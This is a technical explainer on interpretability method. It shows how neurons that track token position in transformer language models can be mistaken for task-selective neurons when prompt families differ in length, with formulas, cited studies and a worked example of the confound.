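# Position neurons mistaken for task or operation neurons in language models

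## Neurons, task selectivity and token position

Neurons are small computing elements inside a language model. Researchers often study a model by looking for the neurons that serve a particular task, such as arithmetic or keeping track of who believes what. They run the model on prompts for two tasks and pick out the neurons whose outputs differ most between them. Some neurons, though, respond mainly to a word's position in the text, regardless of what the text says. If the prompts for one task are longer than the prompts for the other, the outputs of these position neurons will differ too, and the search will mislabel them as task neurons. How this happens depends on what a neuron computes and how it gets information about position.

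### What one neuron computes

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT, Llama, Qwen and most other current text generators, take a sequence of tokens and output a probability for every possible next token. Each token starts as a vector of numbers called its embedding. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it only by adding something to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this running sum the residual stream, which is the usual term in the field.

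A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. At each token, an attention head computes a weight for that token and for every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of their (transformed) vectors, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, puts each of the resulting numbers through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to a vector of the original size. A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle, after the non-linear function. For neuron $u$ at token $t$, the activation is

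$$n_u(t) = g\left(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x_t + b_u\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the residual stream vector at that token (after a normalising step), $w^{\text{in}}_u$ is the neuron's list of input weights, $b_u$ is a constant that many recent models leave out, and $g$ is the non-linear function. The neuron then adds

$$n_u(t)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

to the residual stream at the same token. Training fixes the vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$, so the text affects only how much of it the neuron adds. In the GPT-2 replications that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined, $g$ is a function called GELU, which passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero. The medium-sized version of that model has 98,304 neurons.

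The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that the gated function SwiGLU has replaced functions like GELU in newer models. In a gated block, the activation is a product of two terms, $g(w^{\text{gate}}_u \cdot x_t)\,(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x_t)$, which can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Anyone ranking neurons by activation then has to decide whether a large negative value counts as a large response.

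Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" for values that come straight out of the non-linear function, and "unit" for a single coordinate of any other vector in the model. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the middle vector, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get exactly the same output, so there would be no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Applying a non-linear function to each coordinate separately prevents this, so an individual neuron more plausibly carries meaning than an individual coordinate of the residual stream. Several well-known searches nevertheless use units at the output of whole layers. With both neurons and units, a response to token position can be mistaken for selectivity for a task or operation.

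The formula also shows that a neuron's only input is $x_t$, so it has no direct access to the token's position. If its activation depends on position, an earlier part of the model must have added positional information to the residual stream.

### How position reaches the residual stream

Absolute position is a token's index from the start of the input. Relative position is its distance from some other token, or its place as a fraction of the prompt's length. Attention by itself does not depend on either, so designers usually add position information explicitly, through a position encoding.

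The older scheme learns one vector for every absolute position and adds it to the embedding at the bottom of the model. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, write the starting vector at position $j$ as

$$h_j^{(0)} = e_j + p_j$$

with $e_j$ for the word and $p_j$ for the place. The vector $p_{40}$ is the same in a recipe and in a court judgment. A neuron whose input weights line up with the way $p_j$ changes along the sequence will follow position and pay little regard to the words. GPT-2 and GPT-3 work this way, and it is in GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues found neurons tracking absolute position.

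Most current models use rotary encoding (RoPE) instead. Raschka lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS among them. Rotary encoding adds nothing to the token vectors. Inside each attention head, the current token has a query vector $q_t$ and each visible token has a key vector $k_i$, and the dot product of the two sets how much weight the head gives that token. Rotary encoding turns each query and each key through an angle proportional to its position before taking the dot product. In two dimensions, with $R^{t\theta}$ for a rotation by $t\theta$,

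$$(R^{t\theta} q_t)^\top (R^{i\theta} k_i) = q_t^\top R^{(i-t)\theta} k_i$$

The attention score therefore depends on the two positions only through their difference. Larger vectors are split into pairs of coordinates, and each pair is rotated by its own angle. In theory, a rotary model should be able to tell the fiftieth token from the hundredth only through its relations to other tokens, so one might not expect it to have position neurons like GPT-2's.

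They probably aren't, because of the causal mask. A decoder-only model computes attention weights at token $t$ over tokens $1$ to $t$ and hides everything later. The weights must sum to one, so the number of visible tokens affects how large each weight can be. Kazemnejad and colleagues turned this into a proof that a single layer with no position encoding whatever can recover absolute position. Their construction gives every token an identical key, so that the head at token $t$ spreads its attention evenly, $1/t$ to each visible token. It also gives the start-of-text token, and no other, a value of 1 to pass on. The head's output is then

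$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}$$

which comes to 0.1 at the tenth token and 0.025 at the fortieth. The head writes that number into the residual stream, and the MLP that follows can convert it into $t$.

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them, but Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) have more direct evidence that it does, in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no position encoding. They then froze a trained model and fitted a probe, a small separate network, to guess each token's absolute position (0 to 1023) from its vector at a given layer. At the first layer the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it had a usable signal, and by the middle of the model it did about as well as a probe on a model with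 learned position vectors, though its guesses grew vaguer towards the end of the sequence. They conjectured that the mask was responsible, and tested the idea on a masked language model, which fills in blanks and sees the text in both directions. Without position encoding, that model failed to train, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 147, against about 4 for versions with position encoding.

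A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses it. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the words before a chosen token, the model's loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, but shuffling destroys word order of every kind, so the result is weak evidence about absolute position. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns in models they had trained and found that those of models without positional encoding most resembled those of a relative scheme. This matters less for a study of neurons, because a neuron can track absolute position even if the rest of the model makes little use of it.

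Rotary models have the same causal mask, and it gives them information about absolute position too. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) fitted attention scores from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models as flexibly as possible using relative distance alone, then measured how much more of the variance absolute position could explain. Absolute position explained a significant extra share in every model. One source is the mask, because the sum that normalises the attention weights has more terms at each successive token. The other is the residual stream, which carries position-dependent content into later layers. In Llama-3.2-3B the extra share averaged 0.296 over the first five positions, 0.032 over positions 12 to 24, and 0.003 beyond position 200. Random tokens gave nearly the same overall figure as natural text. The paper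 measured attention, not MLP neurons, so applying its results to neurons is an inference. Still, the results are a concern for studies that use short prompts, because the positional signal changes fastest at the positions where those prompts end.

The newest designs may behave differently. Raschka describes several recent models that omit rotary encoding from some of their layers, and reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model of 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, omits it from all of them. Such models usually mix layers that attend to the whole preceding text with layers that draw mainly on recent tokens. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how the local layers can substitute for an encoding. If each token's vector is roughly an average over the last $w$ tokens, two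 tokens at distance $d$ share $w-d$ terms, so the similarity of their vectors falls off as about $1 - d/w$, and later layers can use that similarity to estimate distance. The paper also cites earlier probing work by Puvvada and colleagues, which found absolute position in models without an encoding whose layers all attend to the whole preceding text, but not in the mixed kind. A result about position neurons in GPT-2 therefore can't be assumed to hold for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also weights the contributions of earlier layers instead of just summing them, as the standard design does, so the account of the residual stream above is only approximate for that model.

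### The usual search for task neurons

Suppose a researcher wants the neurons that handle arithmetic. The first step is to write two prompt families, each a set of prompts that stands for one task. One family might contain questions about who holds an object:

*Ana gave the key to Ben. Who has the key?*

The other might contain arithmetic word problems:

*A baker made 24 rolls in the morning and 18 more after lunch. She packed them into boxes of 6 and sold 5 of the boxes before closing. How many boxes did she have left?*

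Neuroscientists use a "localizer" to find a brain region by contrasting a condition that engages it with one that doesn't. Studies of language models have borrowed this method, using sets of stimuli that vary considerably in size and kind. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adopted a neuroscience localizer directly, contrasting 240 sentences with 240 strings of non-words. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) contrasted only 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs, and 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones.

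The researcher next chooses the read site, the token or tokens at which to record activations. A neuron outputs one number per token, so a 38-token prompt yields 38 numbers per neuron, which the researcher has to reduce to one by pooling. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, kept the value at the last token, a natural choice because the model has processed the whole prompt only at that point. Jamaa and colleagues averaged over all tokens. A third option is to take the maximum, which suits a neuron that fires once, on a single informative word.

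Each neuron now has one number per prompt, and the researcher scores it by how far the two families differ. The simplest score is the difference between the family means, $\bar a_A - \bar a_B$. Its drawback is that a noisy neuron with large activations can beat a quiet neuron that separates the families cleanly. Welch's $t$ corrects for this by dividing by the uncertainty of the difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_A - \bar a_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \dfrac{s_B^2}{n_B}}}$$

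where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of prompts in the two families and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances of the pooled activation within each. Unlike the older Student's test, it does not assume that the two variances are equal. With 100 prompts per family, means of 1.2 and 0.8, and a variance of 0.04 in both, $t$ is about 14. Raise the variance to 4 and the same difference in means gives a $t$ of about 1.4. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took absolute values of the activations before computing $t$, so in their search a strong negative response counts as a strong response.

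The researcher then ranks everything by score and keeps a top fraction, commonly 1 per cent. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (32 layers of 4,096), so 1 per cent is about 1,300. A ranking always produces a top 1 per cent, whether or not the model contains anything specialised for the task. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore ran their search separately on two halves of the data, and found that between 63 and 95 per cent of the selected units recurred, depending on the grammatical phenomenon. When they assigned the labels arbitrarily, the overlap was about 1 per cent. This is good evidence that the selection was not noise, but it would not rule out the effect of a steady difference in length between families, which would show up in both halves. Their sentence pairs are nearly identical, which makes such a difference less of a concern.

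The last step is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the selected activations with zero or an average value and checks whether this hurts performance on the task more than ablating the same number of random units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average when they ablated the selected units, and by 1.7 when they ablated random ones. But Jamaa and colleagues found that removing the top-scoring units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random or bottom-scoring ones. Removing units selected with the arithmetic contrast also impaired performance on false-belief tasks more than removing units selected for false beliefs. A high score alone is not good evidence that the model needs a unit for the task in its label.

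### What the score leaves open

A confound is a property other than the task that differs between the families and also changes the activation. Token position is a confound in the example above. If every word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, the question about the key has 12 tokens and the problem about the baker has 38, so a last-token reading compares position 12 with position 38. A neuron used for arithmetic will have different activations at those two readings, but so will a neuron whose activation merely rises with position. Welch's $t$ is computed only from means, variances and counts, so it can be equally high for both neurons. The score therefore cannot distinguish an effect of task from an effect of position as long as the families differ in both. More prompts of the same kind make the problem worse because they shrink the denominator, which raises the position neuron's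 score along with the arithmetic neuron's.

Mislabeling position neurons can mislead people who edit, monitor or study models. An engineer who amplifies "arithmetic neurons" to improve a model's arithmetic may instead disrupt how it processes any text around the fortieth token, even text without numbers. A monitor that uses a supposed false-belief neuron to detect when a model is reasoning about what its user knows would trigger only on long inputs. If a paper reports that a model uses separate neurons for possession and arithmetic, some of those neurons may appear separate only because the arithmetic prompts were longer.

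## Neurons that respond to position, and how to find them

Researchers found position-tracking units before transformers existed, in recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and pass a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), described a unit that tracks the length of a line. In 2016, Shi and colleagues reported units in translation models that track a word's place in the sentence. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), trained 18 LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network. Fifteen translated English into one of five languages, and three copied English back into English. To find the most important of the 500 units in a model's top encoder layer, the team ranked them by how closely each one correlated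 with its best match in the other models, without using any information about position. They reasoned that a unit is probably important if separately trained models have learned something like it.

To see what the top units responded to, they computed how much of each unit's variance disappears once one knows a word's position in the sentence. This share of variance explained is the simplest measure of dependence on position, and it works equally well for the MLP neurons of a transformer:

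$$\eta^2_u = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathrm{Var}(n_u \mid t)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(n_u)}$$

The denominator is the variance of the activation over all texts and positions. The numerator is the variance across texts at a single position, averaged over positions. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.5 at positions 1 to 20 and 1.5 at positions 21 to 40, and its variance across texts is 0.25 at each position. The difference between the two averages adds another 0.25, so the total variance is 0.5 and position explains half of it.

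In an English–Spanish model, position explained between 63 and 92 per cent of the variance in eight of the top ten units under the strictest ranking, which required a good match in every other model. The other two responded almost entirely to the current word. Under a looser ranking, which required a good match in only one other model, three of the top ten were position units. For one unit that appears in both lists, position explained 77 per cent of the variance and the word explained nearly half. The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because words are not spread evenly over a sentence ("The" tends to come early and a full stop comes last). A unit with a high share for position may therefore still respond to the word.

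These results make reappearance after retraining weaker evidence for a newly found task neuron, because the units that reappeared most reliably were position units. Position units may also be important to the model's performance. Setting the top 50 units to zero lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50. But the top 50 also included other kinds of units, so the drop can't be attributed to position units alone.

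### Position neurons in OPT and GPT-2

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, came across position neurons in transformers while counting "dead" neurons, which never activate, in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Some neurons that looked nearly dead fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. Like GPT-2, OPT models learn a vector for each absolute position. Their activation function, ReLU, turns every negative input into exactly zero, so each neuron is either on or off at a given token.

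The team then searched for such neurons systematically. They ran texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a collection of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code, and recorded how often each neuron was on at each position. Let $f_t$ be the fraction of texts in which the neuron is on at position $t$, and $f$ the average of $f_t$ over all $T$ positions. The score is the mutual information between position and the neuron's on-off state:

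$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \ln\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\ln\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

This score measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is on. If the neuron is on equally often at every position, then $f_t = f$, all the logarithms are zero, and so is the score. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05.

They sorted the neurons that passed into four patterns:

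- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly along the text. The clearest cases are on in certain ranges of positions and off everywhere else.
- Some neurons have a stretch where they are always on and another where they are always off, usually on either side of a single cut-off position.
- Others have only one such stretch. A neuron might be silent for the first few hundred tokens and depend on the text after that.
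- The rest depend strongly on position but are never reliably on or reliably off.

The clearest neurons behaved the same way in encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code. This is better evidence than the score alone, because content can correlate with position within any one kind of text (for example, code files often open with import statements).

Ten oscillatory neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model appear to work as a set. Their ranges have nearly the same shape, each shifted from the last, and together they cover all 2,048 positions with none redundant. Oscillatory neurons were the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters and were absent from the larger ones. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons with both an always-on and an always-off stretch also gave way to neurons with only one. Voita and colleagues took this as a sign that larger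 models rely less on exact absolute position, even though all the models had learned position vectors. Position neurons can still be mistaken for task neurons in a large model, because a neuron that stays silent for the first 30 tokens will separate short prompts from long ones just as well as an oscillatory one.

They also trained two 125-million-parameter models on a smaller dataset, one with position vectors and one without any position encoding. The model without position encoding still developed many strong position neurons, most of which responded to whether a position was above or below some value, but it developed no oscillatory ones. The model with position vectors had strong position neurons after 50,000 training batches, but oscillatory neurons appeared only in the 300,000-batch version. So MLP neurons can pick up position from the causal mask alone, but the mask seems to support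 a coarser code than position vectors do. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports similar evidence from models trained on sequences with the useful information near the beginning or near the end. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the models learned to favour the beginning but not the end, whereas with a sinusoidal or rotary encoding they could learn to favour either.

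Gurnee and colleagues applied the mutual-information method to GPT-2 and found similar neurons, concentrated in the first three layers. They were looking for neurons that recur when the same model is trained from different random starting points. Only 1,253 neurons in their medium-sized model, just over 1 per cent, clearly did. Position neurons were one of the families they identified in this group, which agrees with the LSTM result. They found it slightly odd that such neurons exist, since the learned position vectors could supply the same information directly. Searching only the first few layers can miss some position neurons. In OPT, they became common in the first third of the model, declined, and then became common again in later layers, with weaker patterns.

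### How the range of positions changes the score

The mutual-information score depends heavily on how long the texts are. Take a neuron that is on for exactly half of the positions, regardless of the text. Its average $f$ is 0.5, and every position contributes $\ln(1/0.5)$, so it scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the maximum for an on-off variable. (A nat is the unit of information when one uses natural logarithms.)

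Now take a neuron that is on at the first 10 of 2,048 positions and off at all the others. Here $f = 10/2048 \approx 0.0049$. Each of the 10 on positions contributes $\ln(1/f) \approx 5.32$, and each of the 2,038 off positions contributes $\ln(1/(1-f)) \approx 0.0049$, so

$$I \approx \frac{10 \times 5.32 + 2038 \times 0.0049}{2048} \approx 0.031$$

The neuron scores below the 0.05 threshold, although its state depends only on position. (In bits the score would be about 0.045, still too low.) It would have to be on for at least 18 positions to pass. But over the first 40 positions, about the length of a short word problem, $f$ is 0.25 and the score is 0.562, more than eleven times the threshold.

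The table compares four imaginary neurons on both measures. The first three have an activation of 1 when on and 0 when off.

| Behaviour of the neuron | Mutual information, 2,048 positions | Mutual information, first 40 | Variance explained, 2,048 positions | Variance explained, first 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On at positions 1 to 1,024, then off | 0.693 | 0 | 100% | undefined |
| On at positions 1 to 10, then off | 0.031 | 0.562 | 100% | 100% |
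| On at positions 1 to 10, then on in 1% of texts | 0.021 | 0.528 | 33% | 96% |
| Always on, with a strength proportional to position | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The first neuron gets the highest possible score over long texts, but it can't confound a study whose prompts all end before position 1,024, because its activation never changes there. The second neuron can, because its activation does change within those prompts. Variance explained detects it over both ranges, since the measure is a ratio and a rare event counts in full as long as position accounts for it. In the third row, however, a 1 per cent rate of stray firing cuts the share of variance explained over long texts from 100 to 33 per cent, because there are so many later positions where the neuron can misfire. Over 40 positions, the same rate of stray firing has little effect.

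The fourth neuron shows a different weakness of mutual information as Voita and colleagues computed it. Their calculation uses only whether a neuron is on or off, so it gives zero to a neuron that is always on, even if its activation rises steadily with position. This simplification was reasonable for OPT but is a poor one for gated functions such as SwiGLU, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero. One could sort the activations into several bins before computing the mutual information, but variance explained is easier and probably the better default for current models. With either measure, a study of short prompts has to rerun the search over the positions its own prompts occupy, because a list of position neurons compiled on 2,048-token texts is not a reliable guide to them.

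### What is known about rotary models

Nobody appears to have published a count of position neurons in a current model. There are figures for OPT and GPT-2, but those models use learned position vectors. Positional information also reaches the residual stream in rotary models, but it is unknown how many neurons respond mainly to it.

Some of the most concrete evidence comes from single units of the residual stream. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran models on 2,000 random strings of length 1,000 and averaged the residual stream at each position. Random strings have no openings or endings, so any pattern left in the averages should come from position. They then looked for units whose average rose or fell steadily along the text. Typically, dozens or hundreds of units roughly followed such a trend, and a few followed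 it smoothly, including unit 213 in Mistral-7B and unit 2,393 in Llama-2-7B. Gemma and Qwen1.5 models also had units that tracked position.

Yu and colleagues also tested where the signal in unit 213 comes from. When they lowered the position indices that rotary encoding uses for tokens 400 to 600 by 200, the unit barely changed. When they stopped those tokens from attending to the 400 tokens before them, it changed a lot. The unit therefore seems to follow a token's place under the causal mask, so shifting position indices may not control for it. Subtracting 0.3 from the unit at the tokens of one entry in a 50-entry list also made the model attend more to that entry than to the first one, which it normally favours.

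These are units of the residual stream, not neurons, and their trend with position appears when their values are averaged over many strings. Yu and colleagues note that in a single text, the value depends mainly on the content. Their procedure also has little relevance to short prompts, because they discarded the first 30 tokens, where values are often enormous, and smoothed the rest over windows of 100 tokens.

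For early positions, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, are more informative. They split each residual stream vector into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the text:

$$x_t = p_t + c_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the average vector at position $t$ over 32,000 text samples, and $c_t$ is the remainder. Dong and colleagues applied this decomposition to versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, that they had trained further with rotary encoding, another relative scheme, or no encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had a distinctive $p_t$, and the vectors for all later positions were similar to each other. By the seventh layer, every position had a distinctive $p_t$. Later positions appear to get their position signal from the first few tokens. In the rotary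 version, Dong and colleagues removed from the attention computation whatever distinguished the first four positions from the average position. The position vectors beyond token 256 then bore little resemblance to the originals (cosine similarity fell to 0.17), and perplexity rose from about 6 to over 1,000. The same removal at tokens 4 to 256 had almost no effect.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of how language models do sums, claims that token position doesn't affect the first MLP of Llama-3-8B because the model applies position encoding only inside attention. That doesn't follow, because the first MLP reads the residual stream after the first attention block, with its causal mask, has written to it. Yu and colleagues report that the trend in their units can appear immediately after that block. The claim may still be roughly right for most tokens if, as in TinyLlama, only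 the first few positions stand out this early in Llama-3-8B. But in a prompt that contains only a sum, the operands would be among those positions.

Ruscio and colleagues, who measured attention and found most of the absolute-position signal in the first 25 tokens, also tried to remove that signal. They found the single direction in the residual stream of a small Llama model that best predicted position, and projected it out. The signal fell by only 3 per cent. This is compatible with the large effect that Yu and colleagues got from one unit, because a unit can carry enough positional information to redirect attention while many other directions carry it as well. If the signal is spread that widely, researchers can't expect to remove it from the neurons they study by deleting one direction beforehand.

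A search for position neurons should leave out the first token, or at least report it separately, because many models automatically put a special beginning-of-text token there. A unit that responds to that token looks exactly like one that responds to position 1. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the token to a later position in Llama and Mistral models, much of the attention from later tokens moved with it. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the very large activations in these two model families also follow the token wherever it is placed. In the GPT-2 study, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-text token.

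### From directions to neurons

A direction in the residual stream is a weighted combination of its coordinates. Position can be easy to read along some direction even if no single neuron follows it. To see when a neuron will, put the split $x_t = p_t + c_t$ into the formula for the neuron's input (leaving aside the normalising step):

$$w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x_t = w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot p_t + w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot c_t$$

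The first term varies only with position, while the second depends on the text. A neuron is positional to the extent that the first term varies more than the second, which depends on how its input weights happen to line up with the directions that carry position. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and many such directions, so it would be surprising if the first term were negligible for every neuron. Only measurement can show how many neurons it dominates. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) uses a finer split, with separate terms for the overall average, the position, the text as a whole, and a remainder. The remainder includes responses to particular content at particular positions, which a purely positional average cannot capture.

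The most detailed account of position-like tracking in a recent commercial model concerns learned features. Researchers train a second, much larger set of vectors so that a few of them at a time add up to the model's internal state. A feature is one of these vectors, along with a number for how strongly it is present at each token, and it may draw on many neurons at once. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, used 10 million features to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. (Wes Gurnee also led the GPT-2 study.) To break lines correctly, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line.

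The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged every feature's activation at each character count, much like the search for position neurons. Ten features had smooth profiles. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap and widen as the count rises. They resemble the ten OPT neurons that together cover all positions, except that they are features rather than neurons. The underlying representation is a continuous curve. When the team averaged the residual stream at each of 150 character counts, six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages. Removing those dimensions raised the model's error substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing their contents with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

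Gurnee and colleagues trace the count to attention heads. Five heads in the first layer are enough to predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. They don't establish whether any individual MLP neuron follows the count. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that even a small transformer trained to predict line breaks forms a similar curve, quite suddenly, at about the time in training when its predictions become accurate.

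The count in Claude 3.5 Haiku restarts at every line break, so it is a relative position, measured in characters. In long documents, a search that averages activations only by absolute position would miss this pattern, because line breaks fall at different places in different texts. But many studies use single-line prompts, where the character count grows with every token. A neuron or feature that follows the count would then separate short prompts from long ones as well as any absolute-position neuron could. The LSTM units that Bau and colleagues found also followed a relative position, a word's place in the sentence. A search in a current model should therefore group activations by distance from the last line break and the last sentence boundary, as well as by absolute position. Grouping by the fraction of the prompt completed is less useful. A decoder-only model has no access to the number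 of tokens still to come, so a neuron can follow that fraction only through clues in the text, such as a question that signals the end.

### Running the search on a study's own positions

The range of positions to search depends on the read site. If a study records only the last token, and its prompts are between 12 and 38 tokens long, the search should cover positions 12 to 38. If it averages over all tokens, the search should run from the second token to the end of the longest prompt. Fixed text before the prompt, such as a chat model's instructions, shifts all of these positions later, so the search inputs should begin with text of the same length.

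The search should use texts other than the task prompts, because prompts written from a template have the same kind of word at the same position every time. If the third token is always "the" and the sixth is always a name, a neuron that responds to names will appear to depend on position. Unrelated text from several sources, with each excerpt starting at a random point in its document, avoids most of this problem. Random tokens, which Yu and colleagues and Ruscio and colleagues both used, avoid it entirely, but neurons may behave unusually on them. It seems sensible to run the search on both kinds of text and trust the neurons that follow position in each. If the texts differ in length, later positions will have fewer readings, and the averages in both formulas must weight each position by its number of readings. Cutting every text to the same length is simpler.

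Small samples make neurons look positional when they aren't. With $n$ texts, the average activation at each position is a little off by chance, and both measures count these errors as real differences between positions. For a neuron that has nothing to do with position, the expected mutual information is roughly $1/(2n)$ nats and the expected share of variance explained is roughly $1/n$. Ten texts would produce a mutual information of about 0.05, which equals Voita and colleagues' threshold, and a variance share of about 10 per cent. With 500 texts the figures drop to 0.001 and 0.2 per cent. Texts of 40 tokens take little compute, so there is little reason to use fewer. Shuffling the position labels within each text and computing the scores again shows directly how high they get by chance.

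The cut-off of 0.05 worked for OPT at 2,048 tokens, but it has no justification beyond that, and no one has established an equivalent for variance explained in a rotary model. It is better to publish the score of every neuron labelled task-selective than to report only that none exceeded a cut-off. A low score also doesn't rule out confounding by position. With enough prompts, a neuron can still rank near the top of a contrast between short and long prompts when position explains only a few per cent of its variance.

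## How longer prompts make a position neuron look task-selective

Consider an invented example. A researcher wants to find a model's arithmetic neurons and writes two prompt families of 100 prompts each. Family A contains arithmetic problems, and family B contains questions about who holds an object. The read site is the last token of each prompt. The arithmetic problems tend to be longer, so 80 of the prompts in A end after token 40, compared with 20 of the prompts in B. Among the model's neurons are these three:

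- Neuron P is a position neuron. Its activation is 1 at every token after token 40 and 0 up to that point, whatever the text.
- Neuron T is task-selective. Its activation is 1 on every prompt in family A and 0 on every prompt in family B, whatever the length.
- Neuron M responds to both. Its activation is 0.5 if the prompt is in family A, plus another 0.5 if the token comes after token 40.

P is simplified but realistic, since Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that are on only above or only below a certain position. P is on for 80 out of 100 last tokens in family A, so its mean there is 0.8, compared with 0.2 in family B.

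| Neuron | Mean on A | Mean on B | Difference | Welch's $t$ | Difference due to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 0 |
| T | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | infinite | 1.0 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 28.1 | 0.5 |

The variance of P's activation within each family is about 0.16 (0.1616 with the usual correction for estimating it from a sample), which gives

$$t = \frac{0.8 - 0.2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.1616}{100} + \dfrac{0.1616}{100}}} \approx 10.6$$

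and a $p$-value below $10^{-19}$. T's score is infinite because its activation never varies within a family. The researcher doesn't see the last column. From the others, P looks like a slightly noisy arithmetic neuron, although it has no response to arithmetic at all. M does respond to arithmetic, but the raw difference overstates that response by 60 per cent.

A length gap of 80 to 20 is not extreme. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that token length alone was a very strong predictor of the task in a first comparison of competition mathematics problems with short factual questions. In *Rift* (2026), a study of deception, the lie prompts were longer than the honest ones because they included role-play instructions.

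### The largest difference position can produce

No neuron that depends only on position, with activations between 0 and 1, could score a larger difference than P on these prompts. The limit is the total variation distance between the positions at which the two families end. Write $p_A(\ell)$ for the share of prompts in family A whose last token is at position $\ell$, and $p_B(\ell)$ for the same share in family B. The distance is

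$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell} \left|\,p_A(\ell) - p_B(\ell)\,\right|$$

It is 0 if the families have the same distribution of lengths and 1 if they share no lengths. It is also the fraction of prompts in one family whose lengths would have to change for the two distributions to match.

In the example, suppose that the long prompts in A and B are spread over positions in the same way, and that the short prompts are too. If 10 per cent of the long prompts in each family end at token 45, then $p_A(45)$ is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ and $p_B(45)$ is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. Over all positions after 40, the gaps between $p_A$ and $p_B$ add up to $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The positions up to 40, where $p_B$ is larger, add another 0.6. The total variation distance is half of the 1.2 total, or 0.6.

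To see why this is the limit, let $f(\ell)$ be the activation of a purely positional neuron at position $\ell$. The difference between its two means is

$$\bar a_A - \bar a_B = \sum_{\ell} f(\ell)\left[\,p_A(\ell) - p_B(\ell)\,\right]$$

With $f$ restricted to values between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when $f$ is 1 wherever A has the larger share and 0 everywhere else. What remains is the sum of the positive gaps. Since each family's shares add up to 1, the positive and negative gaps must cancel, so the positive ones make up exactly half of the total. Swapping A and B gives the same limit for negative differences, so

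$$\left|\,\bar a_A - \bar a_B\,\right| \le \mathrm{TV}$$

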